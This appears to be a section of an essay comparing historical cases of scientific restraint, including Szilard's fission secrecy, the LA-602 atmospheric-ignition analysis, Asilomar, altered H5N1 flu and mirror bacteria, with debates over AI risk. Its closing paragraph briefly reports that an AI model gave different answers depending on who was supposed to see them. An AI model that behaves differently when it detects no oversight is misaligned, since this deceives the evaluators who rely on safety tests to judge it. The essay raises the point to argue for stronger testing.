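Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, believed in open science, and feared that losing credit for discoveries would cost them the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. As far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

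The French published partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Joliot in February that he would send a telegram if the Americans agreed on secrecy. When weeks passed without one, the French assumed he had dropped the idea and published their first results. They then read a news release that wrongly implied the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. On 7 April they sent a second paper, which estimated that each split nucleus released three or four neutrons. Soon after it appeared, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

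The second attempt at secrecy succeeded, but only after war had broken out in Europe. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but gave way when a senior colleague at Columbia asked too. In June two physicists at Berkeley published an important step towards making plutonium without realising what it could lead to. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to let a committee of physicists review every paper on fission before publication. Authors whose papers were held back would later get credit for the original date. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

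Weart thinks that keeping the finding about carbon secret may have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they tried to use a rare form of hydrogen instead, but never had enough of it. MIRI concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it fell far behind the American one for other reasons too.

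This case gives some support to both optimists and pessimists. Scientists can organise restraint quickly when they agree about a danger, but one unconvinced group ruined the first attempt. The physicists also withheld only their publications while continuing the research, and several of them went on to build the bomb. By 1944 the threat of a German bomb, which had justified the work, was fading, yet few people at the Los Alamos laboratory asked whether they should continue, according to CERN Courier.

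### Whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere

The bomb's designers also had to consider whether one explosion could kill everyone. It might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing energy that heated the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Edward Teller raised this possibility with colleagues including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work.

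The best-known analysis is LA-602, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the physicists probably used similar reasoning before the test. On his blog, Restricted Data, he mentions an unpublished report from 1943, which he has not seen.

They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to the air with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation:

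safety factor = energy lost / energy gained.

If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists were unsure, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide. Even then, the safety factor fell no lower than about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. That would be a thin margin if a bomb could produce those conditions, but the report concluded that only bombs much larger than any then under consideration could do so, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* notes.

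The physicists still allowed for a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because their argument lacked a good experimental basis. By then several atomic bombs had exploded. In 1979 two scientists at another American weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need twenty times as much heavy hydrogen, and even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them.

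Nobody seems to have agreed in advance how much risk was acceptable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent (2003) argues in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the physicists' analysis could not have produced such a number. Bethe told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

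Physicists were still using loose standards half a century later. Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, a team of physicists examined whether it could create a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. They were confident on theoretical grounds that it could not, but they also used observations of the Moon to calculate upper limits on the risk, and wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected. As he understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the version that included it.

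The atomic bomb case is good evidence that scientists can foresee and understand a danger without first learning from a minor failure. But the physicists had a well-tested theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers have nothing like it. The case is much weaker evidence about restraint, because the calculations gave the result the physicists hoped for. Compton never had to act on his reported view that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

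### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The group planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned Berg that this might be dangerous. Berg was annoyed, but he asked colleagues for their opinions and put the experiment on hold.

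New methods announced in 1973 made this kind of research much easier. Scientists who heard about them at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and it formed a committee led by Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), everyone complied, although nobody enforced the moratorium and some scientists thought it unnecessary.

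In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules. The rules required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments and banned a few. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, required the scientists it funded to follow them. Companies followed them voluntarily, often more strictly than universities did. The authorities relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the research was safe.

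The scientists saw the danger before anyone was hurt and held back while they studied it, which is close to what optimists expect of AI researchers. They did this even though most of them thought the danger improbable and nobody could estimate it well. But they could not show that their precautions had prevented any harm, because the research turned out to be fairly safe. The weakened bacteria they developed, which were supposed to die outside the laboratory, also proved hardier than expected.

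Grace gives an example to show why such precautions might have failed. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and new safety procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of stomach aches, but if the first outbreak would destroy civilisation, the procedures delay it by only about a month.

Critics also thought the conference had defined the problem too narrowly. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Berg and Baltimore thought that keeping to scientific questions was one reason the conference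 succeeded.

Others objected to scientists regulating themselves. Most participants stood to gain if the research continued, and few experts from other fields attended. The organisers planned to avoid a vote on their recommendations, but participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly approved the recommendations. Some critics say dissenters were afraid to speak. Many participants also wanted to avoid government regulation, and a law professor's talk about legal liability for injuries frightened them into agreeing on rules the next day. Asilomar therefore shows that motives scientists have by default, such as fear of lawsuits and regulation, can make them careful. But an assessment designed to keep regulators away may sound more confident than it should.

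Berg and two other leading scientists noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that others' might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. This supports Shah's case for outside auditors, because without them AI companies judge the safety of models they want to release.

### Altered influenza and mirror bacteria

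Biologists faced a similar question in 2011 about experiments that were already finished. Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses. Critics feared that an accident or a copied experiment could start a pandemic.

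The US National Institutes of Health had paid for both projects, but the dispute over their safety began only when the teams tried to publish. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked them to leave out important details. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work and later extended it to about a year. The board dropped its objection in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and journals published them in May and June. In October 2014, after several accidents at US government laboratories, the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new review process.

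The danger of a deadly flu that spreads easily was easy to understand, yet the system for approving research did not stop the experiments. The later pauses affected only further work, and the 2014 pause covered only work that the US government funded. By then the knowledge was public and could not be made secret again.

With mirror bacteria, scientists warned of the danger much earlier. Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

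In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought building them was at least a decade away. Some of the scientists had been working towards it, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that aim. The group did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists have since discussed where to draw the line between the two kinds of work, beginning with a conference in Paris in June 2025.

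The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria showed the clearest foresight in any of these cases, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed. Holding back has also required little sacrifice, since mirror bacteria had no customers and most of the hoped-for benefits come from mirror molecules. If a company later finds a profitable use for the bacteria, the agreement will be much harder to keep.

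### The cases side by side

| Case | When scientists saw the danger | How clear it was | Who had to cooperate | What restraint cost | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Szilard, 5 years before fission was discovered | Doubtful until 1939 | Laboratories in several countries | Credit and perhaps funding | Failed in 1939, held in the US from mid-1940 |
| Burning the atmosphere | Before the first test | Calculable from known physics | One wartime project | Possibly giving up the bomb | Never tested |
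| Recombinant DNA | As the experiments became possible | Speculative | A small field | About 7 months' delay to some research | Yes |
| Altered influenza | Widely debated only after the experiments | Clear harm, disputed odds | Flu laboratories and their funders | Delayed research | For limited periods |
| Mirror bacteria | At least a decade ahead, by their estimate | Strong theory, nothing to test | Few laboratories so far | Little so far | Too early to tell |

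Seeing the danger early did not guarantee success. Szilard failed at first even though he was years ahead of his colleagues, while the biologists of 1974 acted at almost the last moment and succeeded. Unlike Szilard, they had the advantages of well-known scientists leading the effort, a single funder that could enforce the rules, and a short moratorium limited to certain experiments.

Asilomar also supports Grace's reply to Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument, because the scientists paused their experiments before any recombinant organism had hurt anyone. The influenza case is closer to what pessimists expect, because the debate began only after researchers had done the work.

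No group in these cases gave up something very valuable for long because of a danger that remained uncertain. AI developers would have to do so if they stayed in Karnofsky's grey zone.

### Which cases people remember

The five cases are a small sample, and not a random one. MIRI chose Szilard because people had cited him as someone who foresaw a danger and reduced it. Asilomar is famous partly because it was unusual. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* looks for times when scientists called for a moratorium on their own research until they could meet to discuss it, and finds at least two, including Asilomar, and several possible others.

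Suppose scientists handle 20 out of 100 new dangers well. If historians write about 10 of those successes and 10 of the 80 failures, the success rate will look like 50% when it is really 20%. Histories can also understate the success rate, because people remember leaded petrol for the harm it did, while a chemist who quietly abandons a dangerous compound may leave no record.

The historical record can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it. A reader of Restricted Data made this point about physics experiments that might destroy the world, and concluded that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of their safety than it seems.

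The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, collects other cases of restraint, in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from case studies of geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

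These cases are a harder test than the one Shah had in mind, since he expected developers to be careful partly to save their own lives. If people hold back even when others would bear most of the harm, they should be more willing to do so when they might die too. The collection shows that people sometimes hold back despite competition, though Verfassungsblog notes that many assume AI developers won't. But the project looks for cases of restraint, so its collection can't be used to estimate how often people hold back. For that, researchers could take every danger that scientists warned about in a given decade, including the forgotten ones, and find out what happened to each.

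### How AI differs

AI companies have much more money at stake than the scientists at Asilomar did. Berg thought people later lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research because they saw its commercial prospects. He advised scientists to reach an understanding with the public before companies got involved, which is no longer possible with AI. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today. But he thought it had helped that the recombinant DNA field was small, and only a few companies can train the most capable AI models.

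AI also leaves less time to reach an agreement, because models could improve so quickly that an agreement suited to the current ones would be out of date before anyone signed it. About sixteen months passed between Szilard's first letter to Joliot and Breit's agreement with the journals. At the growth rate METR reports for the period since 2023, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would double almost four times in sixteen months, and more than once in the seven months between the call for a moratorium and the Asilomar conference.

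The older dangers, such as nitrogen and bacteria, also did not change depending on whether anyone was watching, and a bacterium cannot fake weakness in a safety test. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave different answers depending on who was supposed to see them. AI researchers who tried to repeat Asilomar would need evidence that their models behave just as safely when the models detect no oversight.
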